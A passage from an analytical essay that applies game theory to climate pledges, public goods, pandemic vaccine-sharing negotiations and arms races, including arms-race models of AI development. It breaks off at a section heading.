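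The ratio can't show that the other countries pledged *in return*. In the ten-country game, the other nine together make nine units of effort for every unit one country makes, so the ratio is 9 even though every country is free-riding and none is reciprocating. The ratio also depends on its baseline, because overstating a country's future emissions makes its pledge look more generous. To establish reciprocity, a researcher needs to know how other countries' pledges change when one country's pledge changes.

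In *From Gridlock to Ratchet*, Rowan (2025) compares the targets countries set in 2015 with the ones they set around the Glasgow climate summit of 2021. Of the 112 countries whose targets he could compare, 73 strengthened them, 9 kept them the same and 30 weakened them. He argues that neither free-riding nor domestic conflict easily explains why so many countries strengthened their targets, because the Paris Agreement had gained no powers of enforcement and supporters of climate action had not come to power everywhere at once.

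Rowan tested whether a country's 2021 target depended on the 2015 targets of its main trading partners and of fellow members of international organizations. If countries exploit one another's efforts, strong targets among trading partners should lead to weaker ones at home. If domestic conflict decides everything, there should be no relationship. He found instead that when trading partners' 2015 targets were one percentage point stronger on average, a country's own 2021 target was about one point stronger too, after allowing for its 2015 target.

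Once Rowan took shared membership of organizations into account, the connection with trade faded, but the connection with political partners mostly remained. He interprets this as *conditional cooperation*, in which governments do more when countries they know well have done more. However, countries that share many organizations often have similar economies and politics, so their domestic coalitions may have strengthened at the same time. When he allowed for differences between regions, the estimate for political partners stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. His results also concern targets, which are easier to announce than to meet.

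In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) uses data from 1990 to 2024 and finds that a country is more likely to pass climate laws after a year in which other countries passed many. The strictness of environmental policy also rises together across countries. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that governments do less when others do more. But in a given year, the number of laws passed by all other countries is almost the same whichever country is left out. The finding about laws therefore shows mainly that busy years for climate law tend to follow busy years, which could happen because solar panels became cheaper everywhere. Melnick allows for steady trends within each country and describes the results as correlations, not proof of cause.

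His other test uses American presidential elections. In 2016 Donald Trump promised to leave the Paris Agreement, and in 2020 Joe Biden promised to take part in it. If governments make up for one another's inaction, other countries should have passed more climate laws after Trump's victory and fewer after Biden's. After the 2016 election, the chance that a country would pass a climate law in a given month fell by about 2 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from no change. After the 2020 election, it rose by about 7 points, compared with an average of about 12 percent.

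The increase is large, but Melnick estimated it from trends over about four years on each side of the election, a period that includes the pandemic and the recovery programmes that followed. He reports that the result holds in further checks, including some that allow for calendar months and country trends. Still, the 2020 election coincided with many other changes, and the 2016 result fits Aklin and Mildenberger's view as well as his own.

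Melnick explains the pattern with a model of two countries that are unsure whether a green economy will be profitable, though each has some private information about it. One moves first, and the other watches. A large effort by the first country leaves less for the second to add, which tempts the second to free ride. But it also suggests that the first country has good reason to expect a profit, which encourages the second to invest. When the encouragement outweighs the temptation, the second country does more because the first did more. Free-riding is still present in this model, so a positive correlation between countries' policies doesn't rule it out. Melnick also points out that showing countries respond to each other in a particular direction doesn't show that they do as much as would be best for everyone.

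### The second American withdrawal from Paris

Trump ordered another withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. The theories differ about how other countries should respond.

| Account | Expected response when a large emitter leaves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Free-riding, with constant benefits** | No change | Each country was already doing only what paid for itself |
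| **Free-riding, with shrinking benefits** | Slightly more effort | Each unit of effort is now worth a little more |
| **Conditional cooperation** | Less effort, especially by close partners | Governments match what their partners do |
| **Learning** | Less effort | The departure suggests that green policy may not pay |
| **Domestic conflict** | No change, unless it strengthens or weakens groups at home | Domestic groups decide policy |

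If other countries carry on as before, the result will fit both the first row and the last, as it did after Kyoto. Early responses are also hard to interpret. In September 2025, China announced that it would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. It set this target after the United States had turned away, which could be evidence that governments act regardless of others, but the target was modest, which could be evidence of free-riding or conditional cooperation. We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing what China would have pledged if the United States had stayed.

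*The Paris Agreement Turns 10* (Kustova, Dietz and colleagues, 2025) describes the agreement's first decade as a mixed success. Its institutions are largely in place, but gaps remain in ambition, fairness and results. The agreement's designers hoped that transparency and gentle pressure from other governments would lead to deeper cooperation. This plan is sensible if governments can do what they promise, but in a divided country the pressure falls on a government that may already agree, while people in the coal regions can veto its policies.

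Those who emphasise domestic conflict therefore recommend more effort at home. *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation*, a British Academy paper, argues that future cooperation depends on navigating national political battles, and calls for investment in governments' ability to manage the disruption that the energy transition will cause. In the coal example, this would mean making the offer of 4 believable, perhaps by paying before the mines close.

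A climate club could also change a divided country's decision, depending on who pays the penalty. If the club taxes the exports of clean industry, it punishes a group that already supports the policy and leaves the coal regions' choice unchanged. If it taxes steel from the coal regions and they would lose 4 from the tax, they will prefer the policy, under which they lose 3. The country will then join, and in a model with one player per country, the club will appear to have overcome free-riding. But the coal regions, much like Gruber's reluctant members, will have voted for a policy that leaves them 3 worse off than before the club existed.

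## Assuming that a public good is good for everyone

When a modeler adds the coal regions' loss to clean industry's gain, the total hides the loss. People often overlook losses from public goods in a similar way, partly because the name suggests something good for the public. In economics, a *public good* is *non-rival*, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for anyone else, and *non-excludable*, meaning that keeping people from using it would be impossible or too expensive. Cowen, in *Public Goods*, gives the example of a fireworks show. People can watch from their backyards without paying, so the show may never happen even if it would be worth ten dollars to each of them.

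This definition does not require everyone to want the good. A neighbour whose dog is terrified of fireworks is exposed to the show too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* points out that people cannot "opt out" of consuming a public good, and that a playground might be a "public bad" for some people.

### Street lights for three residents

Ann, Ben and Cora live on a dark lane where street lights would cost $60. Ann and Ben would each pay up to $60 to have them. Cora is an amateur astronomer and would pay up to $40 to keep the lane dark. The council installs the lights and taxes each resident $20.

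| | Value of the lights | Tax | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| **Ben** | 60 | 20 | +40 |
| **Cora** | −40 | 20 | −60 |
| **Total** | 80 | 60 | +20 |

The lights are worth 80 in total and cost 60, so they pass a cost-benefit test. But Cora would refuse them even if Ann and Ben paid for everything, because she would still lose 40.

A modeller who knows only the totals might replace the three residents with three average ones. Each then values the lights at about 27, pays 20 and gains about 7. Everyone gains in this model, so Cora's only apparent reason for refusing to pay is that she hopes to enjoy the lights while her neighbours pay for them.

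According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, providing a public good can be a Pareto improvement if people's valuations add up to more than the cost. This is true if people can pay different amounts. The council could charge Ann and Ben 50 each and pay Cora 40. That would cover the cost, leave Ann and Ben 10 better off and leave Cora no worse off.

When people split the cost of a public good equally, somebody can lose even if everyone likes the good. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100. It costs 150, so splitting the cost leaves each of them 25 better off. If Bob valued it at 130 and Sally at 70, the total value would be the same, but Sally would pay 75 for something worth 70 to her.

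In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed judging a change by whether the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. The street lights pass this test too, because Ann and Ben gain 80 between them after tax and Cora needs only 60 to be compensated. However, the test does not require anyone to pay her, and if nobody does, the lights are not a Pareto improvement.

Defenders of the test can reply that a council makes many decisions. If the residents took turns losing, each would gain 40 twice and lose 60 once over three such projects, ending up 20 ahead. All three could sensibly agree to use the test every time and avoid having to work out compensation. But this works only if the losses rotate. If Cora loses every time, she is 180 worse off after three projects, while Ann and Ben are each 120 better off. The test also measures losses by what people would pay, so it tends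 to give less weight to the losses of poor people, who can't pay much.

### Free riders and honest holdouts

In *The Limits of Government* (1991), the philosopher David Schmidtz called people like Cora *honest holdouts*. Unlike a free rider, an honest holdout refuses to pay for a shared good because they do not want it at that price, or at all. The review essay *Public Goods and the Justification for the State* explains why the difference matters to Schmidtz. The public goods argument for the state attracts many people because it seems to require so little, since the state forces people to pay only for something they want. But if some of them are honest holdouts, the state is forcing them to pay for other people's projects, which is much harder to justify.

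Schmidtz suggests raising the money without force through an *assurance contract*, in which each person's pledge is binding only if enough others also pledge. This removes the fear of wasting money on a project that fails, but people can still free ride. A stricter version cancels the project unless everyone signs. Ben then has no reason to refuse, because refusing would leave him with no lights and a gain of 0 instead of 40. The only people with a reason to refuse are honest holdouts like Cora, who refuses because signing would leave her 60 worse off.

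He draws three conclusions. If there are no honest holdouts, the state doesn't need to force anyone, because a contract that requires unanimity will work. If there are some and we know who they are, we can require unanimity among the others. If we think there are some but can't tell who they are, force may be necessary, but we then have to justify using some people as means to other people's ends.

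Leaving the honest holdouts out of the contract works well for people who have no use for the good, but not for people it harms. If Ann and Ben pay 30 each, Cora pays nothing but still loses her view of the stars. She would need compensation or a veto.

The contract also gives people a reason to lie. According to the review essay, if the organisers may try again without those who refused, a free rider can pretend in the first round not to want the good. Suppose Ann values the lights at 70. If Ben says he prefers the dark, Ann may give up on him and pay the whole 60 herself, and Ben gets lights worth 60 without paying. The organisers could prevent this by committing to a single attempt, if people believe them.

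Klosko (1992), in a review of the same book, objects that requiring unanimity gives enormous leverage to anyone who refuses. Cora needs 60 in compensation, but she could hold out for nearly all of the 80 that Ann and Ben stand to gain. Klosko adds that in a large society, nobody may be able to tell whether a particular person has contributed. So the contract might distinguish Ben from Cora on a small lane where the offer is made once, but it would be much less useful for national defence.

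### Goods that become public by choice

Whether a good is public can depend on how people decide to provide it. The review essay on Schmidtz discusses whether it is better to spray a large area against mosquitoes or to wear repellent. Spraying is a public good, since it protects everyone in the area, but a bottle of repellent is a private good. A resident who reacts badly to the pesticide can't avoid it if the town sprays, but she can choose not to use repellent that the town hands out. A modeler who describes mosquito control as a public good has already assumed that the town will spray.

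Whether a good is public also depends on technology and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio stations once had no easy way to keep people from tuning in, but digital broadcasters do. It also reports a suggestion, which Cowen passed on from Boudewijn Bouckaert, that a good may be public *because* the government provides it, since companies have no reason to invent ways of charging for something the government gives away. This can't explain every case, because nobody is likely to find a way to charge people for clean outdoor air. But the modeler should check whether some other way of providing the good would let people decline it. On the lane, shielded lamps might satisfy Ann and Ben and keep most of Cora's sky dark.

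### Market failure as a diagnosis

Public goods are a standard type of *market failure*, in which voluntary trade leaves possible gains unrealised. *The Failure of Market Failure* (Zerbe and McCurdy 1999) describes how the use of this idea changed. Economists first used it to explain why governments might need to spend money at all. Policy analysts later used it to diagnose problems, and some textbooks print tables that match each kind of failure with a suitable intervention. In 1993 an American executive order required officials to analyse the need for new regulations, and under its guidelines they had to establish whether the problem was a "significant market failure".

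Zerbe and McCurdy object that analysts can find market failures anywhere they look. A neighbour's failure to plant flowers counts as one if the flowers would raise the value of nearby houses by more than they cost. Like Calabresi, they reason that people forgo such gains when the transaction costs are too high. Calling the result a market failure does not establish whether a government could lower those costs.

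They also argue that the diagnosis has often been wrong. In an article in Regulation magazine, they discuss lighthouses, a textbook example of something that only a government would provide. Ronald Coase found that private owners had built most English and Welsh lighthouses in the seventeenth century and still ran 22 of 46 in 1820. But the owners relied on the Crown for the right to levy tolls, and customs officials sometimes collected them. The example therefore shows that the government did not have to run the lighthouses, but not that they could be funded without force. A captain who knew the coast too well to need a lighthouse presumably paid the same toll as everyone else.

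Zerbe and McCurdy would replace the diagnosis with a case-by-case comparison, in which the government intervenes if the benefits exceed the costs of intervening. This is a better test of efficiency, but it doesn't help Cora, since the street lights pass it. The same problem arises in one of their own examples. Highway departments melt ice with salt, which damages cars, bridges and the environment. An alternative would cost the departments $1 billion a year more and prevent $1.9 billion of damage. Zerbe and McCurdy infer from the lack of such a policy that transaction costs within government are high. They may be right, but a simpler explanation is that highway departments would pay the extra billion and other people would get the benefit.

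In *A Theory of the Theory of Public Goods*, Holcombe (1997) asks why public goods theory is so popular when governments produce many goods that don't fit the definition and companies sell some that do, such as software. He argues that the theory serves the people who run the government. Public education makes teachers government employees, so he thinks they have a reason to teach that the government acts in the public interest, and he counts public goods theory as part of that teaching.

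This is a claim about motives, and a theory that is convenient for its teachers can still be true. Holcombe was a professor at a state university when he published it, so people can resist the incentive. But a more modest version of his claim is useful. If the department that would install the street lights also decides how much each resident values them, it has a reason to record Cora as a free rider.

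### What the theory says about different valuations

Economists who work on public goods have long recognized that people value them differently. The standard condition for efficient provision adds up each person's own valuation, and taxes that match what each person gains at the margin are called *Lindahl taxes*. If the council applied the same idea to the lane, it would pay Cora. But the government can't observe valuations, so people who expect to be taxed according to what they report have a reason to understate how much they want the good, while people who expect compensation, like the town of Lower, have a reason to exaggerate their losses.

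James Buchanan, an economist who was often critical of government, wrote in *Which Goods Should Be Public* that the theory of public goods is not a theory of who should supply them, though many scholars have read it that way. The theory also doesn't imply that everyone gains from a public good. The misframing happens when a modeler infers that everybody would be better off with a good from the fact that nobody can be kept from using it.

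Free-riding is also a real problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes two forms. In one, some people contribute and others benefit without paying. In the other, nobody contributes, so the good doesn't exist. Suppose Cora moves away and the price of the lights rises to 80. If Ann and Ben split the cost, each gains 20. If one pays alone, that person loses 20 and the other gains 60. If neither pays, both get 0. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would welcome a binding agreement to split the cost. A critic who treated every call for a public good as a disguised conflict of interest would overlook their shared interest in such an agreement.

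### From local to global public goods

In 1999 the United Nations Development Programme published *Global Public Goods*, edited by Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern. They argued that problems such as disease and financial crises increasingly cross borders, and that no government has enough reason to deal with them alone. They therefore called for international cooperation to provide global public goods, which they defined as goods whose benefits extend across countries, groups of people and generations.

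Unlike the economic definition, this one requires a good's benefits to reach nearly everyone, so by definition such a good can't harm many people. A good that is merely non-rival and non-excludable may still harm Cora. It matters which meaning a speaker intends, because someone can show that a policy's effects are non-excludable, call it a global public good, and then rely on this definition to suggest that every country gains.

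David Long and Frances Woolley argued in *Global Public Goods: Critique of a UN Discourse* (2009) that the concept of a global public good is poorly defined and that its users avoid analytical problems by retreating into abstraction. They accepted that it might work well as rhetoric, but said analysts need to break large goods such as "health" or "peace" into parts and examine each one.

Kaul and her colleagues had already dealt with part of this problem in a second volume in 2003. They wrote that a good should be public in who consumes it, who takes part in decisions about it, and how its net benefits are distributed. This is a reasonable standard for judging a policy, but calling a policy a public good doesn't show that it meets the standard. Climate protection is the usual example of a global public good, and a country's coal regions can still lose from it.

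### Sharing viruses and sharing vaccines

"Pandemic preparedness" is worth breaking into parts because it includes both public and private goods. Once scientists publish the genetic sequence of a new virus, anyone can use it without leaving less for others, so it is close to a pure public good. A dose of vaccine is a private good because only one person can have it, and in the first months of a pandemic there are not enough doses for everyone.

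In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus with the World Health Organization. Its government objected that foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians might not be able to get. Withholding the samples was dangerous for everyone, including Indonesians, but it was one of the few ways the country had to bargain for vaccines.

Governments are now negotiating over the same exchange. The WHO assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but left the rules on sharing pathogens and benefits to an annex. Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026) reports that countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish this annex. Under the plan, participating manufacturers would give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, and the WHO would distribute them according to risk and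 need.

The invented numbers in the table illustrate why agreement is difficult. They are vaccine doses in the first six months, in millions. "Provider countries" are where a new virus is found, and "manufacturing countries" make the vaccine.

| | Provider countries | Manufacturing countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No agreement, slow sharing** | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| **Fast sharing, voluntary donations** | 10 | 140 | 150 |
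| **Fast sharing, binding 20 percent** | 30 | 120 | 150 |

If each side wants as many doses as possible, either agreement is better for both sides than no agreement. Comparing the first row with either of the others therefore shows a coordination failure. But the dispute is about the 20 million doses that separate the second row from the third, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

Cullinan (2026) reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost all the regional groups that spoke at the start of the eighth round of talks, in September 2026, demanded standard contracts with manufacturers. The European Union's chief negotiator had criticised such demands as a "transactional approach". Indonesia answered that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to.

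The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) compares the Africa Group's proposal with the EU's. Both include legally binding contracts, a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, and identifiers for tracing samples and the data drawn from them. The Africa Group wants provider countries to keep control of their samples and raw data, and users to accept binding obligations early. The EU wants more flexible terms and wants to build on existing laboratories and databases. It also warns that strict contracts from the earliest stages of research could slow the work, burden small companies and encourage people to bypass the system.

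This warning is partly a factual prediction, and it could change the figures in the table. If binding contracts slowed research so much that the total fell below about 119 million doses, manufacturing countries would get fewer than the 95 million they have without an agreement. Around that threshold, provider countries would still get nearly 24 million, more than twice what they get from voluntary donations. So both sides could accept the EU's prediction and still rank the agreements differently.

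*Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes the opening of the ninth round of the talks in November. The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told negotiators that a pathogen threat anywhere can become a threat everywhere. He urged them to agree on a workable and fair system that they could strengthen later. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group and three other countries, warned against "access by design and benefit by convenience".

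Tedros is right that the threat is shared, which reduces the conflict of interest. A dose given abroad may also protect people in manufacturing countries by preventing infections from reaching them. But this protection alone would give those countries reason to prefer the binding rule only if they gained more from each of the 20 million doses abroad than from using it at home. That may be true of the first doses at the site of an outbreak, but it is much less likely to be true of all 20 million.

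His advice to agree now and improve the system later also leaves provider countries with less to offer in return for a larger share of vaccines, because they will already have promised to share samples quickly. How much they have to offer today is disputed. Pakistan's delegate acknowledged the view that manufacturers can obtain the sequences anyway, but replied that finding data somewhere is not the same as having timely, lawful and traceable access to it.

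Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group, reported that some delegations saw no reason to rush after the eighth round of talks, given the stakes. Fearon would expect this when the terms will bind the parties for a long time. When the ninth round ended on 13 November, Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reported progress on both access and benefits, with three more sessions planned for January to March. According to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments still aim to have the annex ready for the assembly in May 2027.

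### Is AI safety a global public good?

In September 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In a statement, they called on states to recognise AI safety as a global public good, because people everywhere would suffer if humans lost control of an advanced AI system or someone used one to cause a catastrophe. They proposed agreements on preparing for emergencies, a framework requiring developers to show that their systems are safe, and independent research on safety and verification. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published by Kayla Blomquist and colleagues in 2025, discusses the implications and challenges of the idea.

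There is a strong case for calling protection against a worldwide catastrophe a public good. Nobody could be excluded from the protection, and very few people want the catastrophe. Free-riding is also likely. A company that finds a way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI systems bears the whole cost of the research, but if it publishes the method, its competitors can use it for free. Companies may therefore do too little of this research, or keep the results to themselves, and public funding could help almost everyone.

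But "AI safety" covers several things, and some of them resemble the street lights more than the fireworks. People can agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and still disagree about how much to give up to make it less likely. Suppose a rule delays new AI systems by five years. Someone with a fatal illness who hopes that AI will speed up the search for a cure may reject a delay that long, even though they want to avoid the catastrophe as much as anyone. They are not free riding, even if they are wrong about the cure or the risk.

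The costs of safety rules also fall unevenly. If every developer must pass expensive tests, a large company can spread the cost over millions of customers, while a small one may have to close. Three countries could easily value the same rule at 60, 60 and −40. The total is 80, so the rule would pass a cost-benefit test, but the third country would still have a reason to refuse it.

Governments may also disagree about what "safe" means. One may consider a chatbot unsafe if it criticises the ruling party, while another considers it unsafe if it refuses to. A shared standard could be non-rival and non-excludable, yet each government might still prefer having no standard to adopting the other's. Funding more research would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about values.

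Supporters of the Venice statement could reply that they had catastrophes in mind, not political censorship or the fortunes of small companies. That is fair, and it is a reason to apply the term "public good" to specific proposals. A published method for checking whether a developer has kept to an agreed limit is a public good that nearly every government could use, but the limit itself needs a separate argument, addressed to those who would lose by it.

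## Assuming that rivals both prefer mutual restraint

Rivals can most easily agree to limit AI development or missiles when they would all rather hold back together than race. Models of arms races usually assume that all rivals have this preference.

### Three reasons to build the same missiles

Suppose two countries, North and South, each choose whether to build missiles ("arm") or not ("restrain"). North has the usual prisoner's dilemma ranking, so it arms regardless of what South does. The table gives three possible rankings for South.

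| South's ranking, from best to worst | Why South arms | What a reliable treaty does for South |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain, only South arms, both arm, only North arms | It expects North to arm | Helps |
| Only South arms, both restrain, both arm, only North arms | Arming is better whatever North does | Helps |
| Only South arms, both arm, both restrain, only North arms | Arming is better whatever North does | Harms |

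The last two rows differ only in the order of "both restrain" (R) and "both arm" (P). Swapping them turns a prisoner's dilemma into a one-sided deadlock, just as Lower's dislike of fishing limits did on the lake. South builds missiles in all three rows, so North can't determine which row is right from satellite photographs of South's launch sites.

South could have the last ranking for ordinary reasons. It may want a province that it can't take without missiles, expect to win the arms race, or need the missiles against a third country. Its generals and arms manufacturers may also want them whatever North does. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, observes that cooperation is especially hard when a military-industrial complex makes a state value arms for their own sake.

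### The security dilemma and its critics

The political scientist Jervis used the term *security dilemma* for the fact that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet before the First World War, British Foreign Secretary Sir Edward Grey complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans knew that in any quarrel, Britain could seize their colonies and trade.

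Jervis analyses the problem with both the stag hunt and the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In his stag hunt, every state has the first ranking in the missile table, but the states can still end up in an arms race because each may doubt that the others understand the situation or can control themselves. Even a government that trusts its neighbour today can't be sure about the neighbour's next government.

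He thinks the dilemma is driven most strongly by each state's fear of being the only one to show restraint. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. The American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb was partly about whether the United States could safely wait. Opponents of the programme thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

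Jervis also found a 1903 British army memorandum that left out mutual restraint, the outcome a modeler most needs to consider. It compared three possibilities for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. It concluded that Britain should build. Jervis says that leaving out the possibility that neither country would build strongly biased the analysis.

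In 1996 the political scientist Randall Schweller objected that theories built on the security dilemma assume that no state wants more than security. If every state wants only to keep what it has, then none has anything to fear except misunderstanding. But some states have wanted conquest, and reassurance does not remove that motive. Wagner had made a related complaint, that scholars used the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the security dilemma to blame conflict on the lack of a world government rather than on aggressive governments. The two disagreed about other things, and Schweller (2010) replied to a critique by Wagner in *The logic and illogic of the security dilemma and contemporary realism*.

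A defender can answer that the residents don't know whether the town has burglars. With Skyrms's payoffs for the stag hunt, a hunter who thinks that one partner in three is a cheat should take the hare. States that want only security may therefore race because some other state might be greedy. Rosato goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, arguing that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right, we can infer very little about what a great power wants from competition alone, since peaceful and greedy ones would both compete.

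Schweller's objection still matters when choosing a remedy, because inspections and promises can calm a frightened state but give a greedy one time to prepare. Jervis himself warned that people who are very alert to the security dilemma are more likely to treat an aggressor as an insecure defender of the status quo. Partly because of their views about how the First World War began, British leaders were inclined to believe that Hitler wanted only to correct limited and legitimate grievances. Their policy "helped destroy Europe", though it would have suited a Germany with only those aims.

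### Plous and the perceptual dilemma

Rivals can also make the opposite mistake and see a conflict of interest where they share an interest. The psychologist Scott Plous thought this had happened in the nuclear arms race. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he surveyed US senators and stand-ins for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both governments' public declarations. He concluded that a "perceptual dilemma" might describe the race better than a prisoner's dilemma.

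In *The Nuclear Arms Race*, Plous (1993) gives three conditions for a perceptual dilemma. Each side prefers mutual arms reductions to any other outcome, considers disarming while the other arms the worst outcome, and thinks the other would most like to be the only one armed.

North and South both have the stag hunt payoffs used for Bill and Rose's fair swap, 4 for mutual restraint and 2 for mutual arming. But North thinks that South has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and will arm whatever North does. North expects 1 if it restrains and 2 if it arms, so it arms. South reasons the same way about North. Each side then sees the other arm and takes this as confirmation of its mistaken belief, as Bill did with his belief about Rose's cap.

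The evidence for this is suggestive but indirect. A senator has an obvious reason to tell a researcher that he would prefer disarmament, and stand-ins for Soviet leaders may not have shared those leaders' preferences. Plous later asked members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset to estimate what American and Soviet leaders wanted. Those politicians had less reason to flatter either superpower, but they were guessing. Plous accepts that the superpowers' preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but argues that they no longer did by the time he wrote.

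A second article by Plous, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1987), reports his experiment in which some subjects were in a prisoner's dilemma and others in a perceptual dilemma. Keeping to the status quo sustained competition in both, but a strategy of disarmament initiatives drew significantly more cooperation from subjects in the perceptual dilemma. This makes sense, because a player who likes mutual restraint best has a reason to answer an initiative in kind, while a player in a prisoner's dilemma earns more by exploiting it.

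Plous therefore recommends a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit, which caps the damage if the other side turns out to have the third ranking in the missile table. Jervis similarly suggests breaking a large exchange into small ones, so that each side can see whether the other has cooperated before risking much more.

### Racing to build AI

Several models treat the development of advanced AI as an arms race. In most of them, the rivals would all gain from restraint, but "restraint" means different things in different models, and each meaning requires different assumptions about the rivals.

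*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

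Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 1, nobody knows how capable any team is, and enmity (*e*) is 1. With two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If two teams halve their enmity to 0.5, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. At *e* = 1, each of the two teams expects a payoff of 0.25 from the race, because it has an even chance of winning and an even chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If both took full precautions, each would expect 0.5, so they share an interest in a safety agreement.

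A team can lose that interest once it knows it is behind. If *e* is 1, it gets 0 whether the leader succeeds or causes a disaster, so it gains nothing from the leader's precautions. If *e* were 1.2, it would get −0.2 from the leader's success and would prefer the disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention enmity above 1 but leave it out of the model. A government might nonetheless sincerely believe that permanent rule by its enemy would be worse than a disaster with survivors.

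More information doesn't necessarily reduce the risk in this model. In the example with two teams and *e* = 1, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capabilities, and it is also 67 percent if they learn everyone's. Inspectors who checked the teams' precautions should therefore avoid revealing which team was ahead.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, apply similar reasoning to companies. They argue that competition could create a collective action problem, in which companies develop AI less responsibly than they should. They name five factors that affect whether companies cooperate, which closely match Jervis's list: the value of each of the four outcomes, and how far a company trusts the others. All the companies will welcome a remedy only if each prefers a careful industry to a careless one, even after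 accounting for how taking care affects its own competitive position. A company whose main advantage is releasing products quickly may not prefer a careful industry. Askell and colleagues leave open whether the problem would arise if governments, rather than companies, were developing AI.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address people who want the United States to race China to build *superintelligence*, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly every mental task. These people assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that racing is still a mistake.

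"The Manhattan Trap" argues that two rival states would both prefer mutual restraint to a race to build superintelligence, for three reasons. A state that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack its rival's data centres before the system is finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the country that built it if its makers lost control. And the few people in charge of it would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would threaten democracy. Because each state would race only if it thought the other would, the paper calls the situation a "trust dilemma", which is another name for a stag hunt.

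Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraining alone. (Their table fits this argument only if it lists the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, restraint would be best for each state whatever the other did.) With these payoffs, a state should restrain if it thinks the chance that the other will too is more than one in nine. They infer that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough.

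The low threshold depends heavily on giving a state that restrains alone a payoff of 0. If that payoff were −7, a state would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival will restrain itself, and at −71 it would need to be more than 90 percent sure. The assumption of a decisive military advantage makes such numbers plausible, because a state that restrains alone ends up at its rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman themselves count as a worst case. They could reply that racing is nearly as bad, since it could also end in war, loss of control or defeat. In that case the gap between the payoffs for racing together (1) and restraining alone (0) can stay small. How much verification is enough therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks the race is, and governments disagree about that.

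Another of their examples depends on the assumption that states only want to survive. In it, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese dominance. The United States counts these as equally bad, so it builds. Inspections that cut the 20 percent chance to less than 10 percent would make holding back safer. But Schweller's objection applies here too, because a government that also wanted the wealth or influence superintelligence might bring could still prefer to build. And a ruler who already holds most of the power in a country might welcome the third danger, concentrated power.

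Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals too much about a state's defences. Katzke and Futerman, who cite this research, think arms control has better prospects for superintelligence, because a project to build it would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI.

Later work gives more reasons for restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

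A more dangerous race doesn't always make restraint easier, however. If each state still most prefers to race alone, but mutual racing becomes the worst outcome for both, the game becomes Chicken. Jervis explains that each player then tries to make the other back down by convincing it that it will never back down itself. Two governments that both dread a race could therefore each announce that they will race whatever the other does.

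### The same catastrophe, three different games

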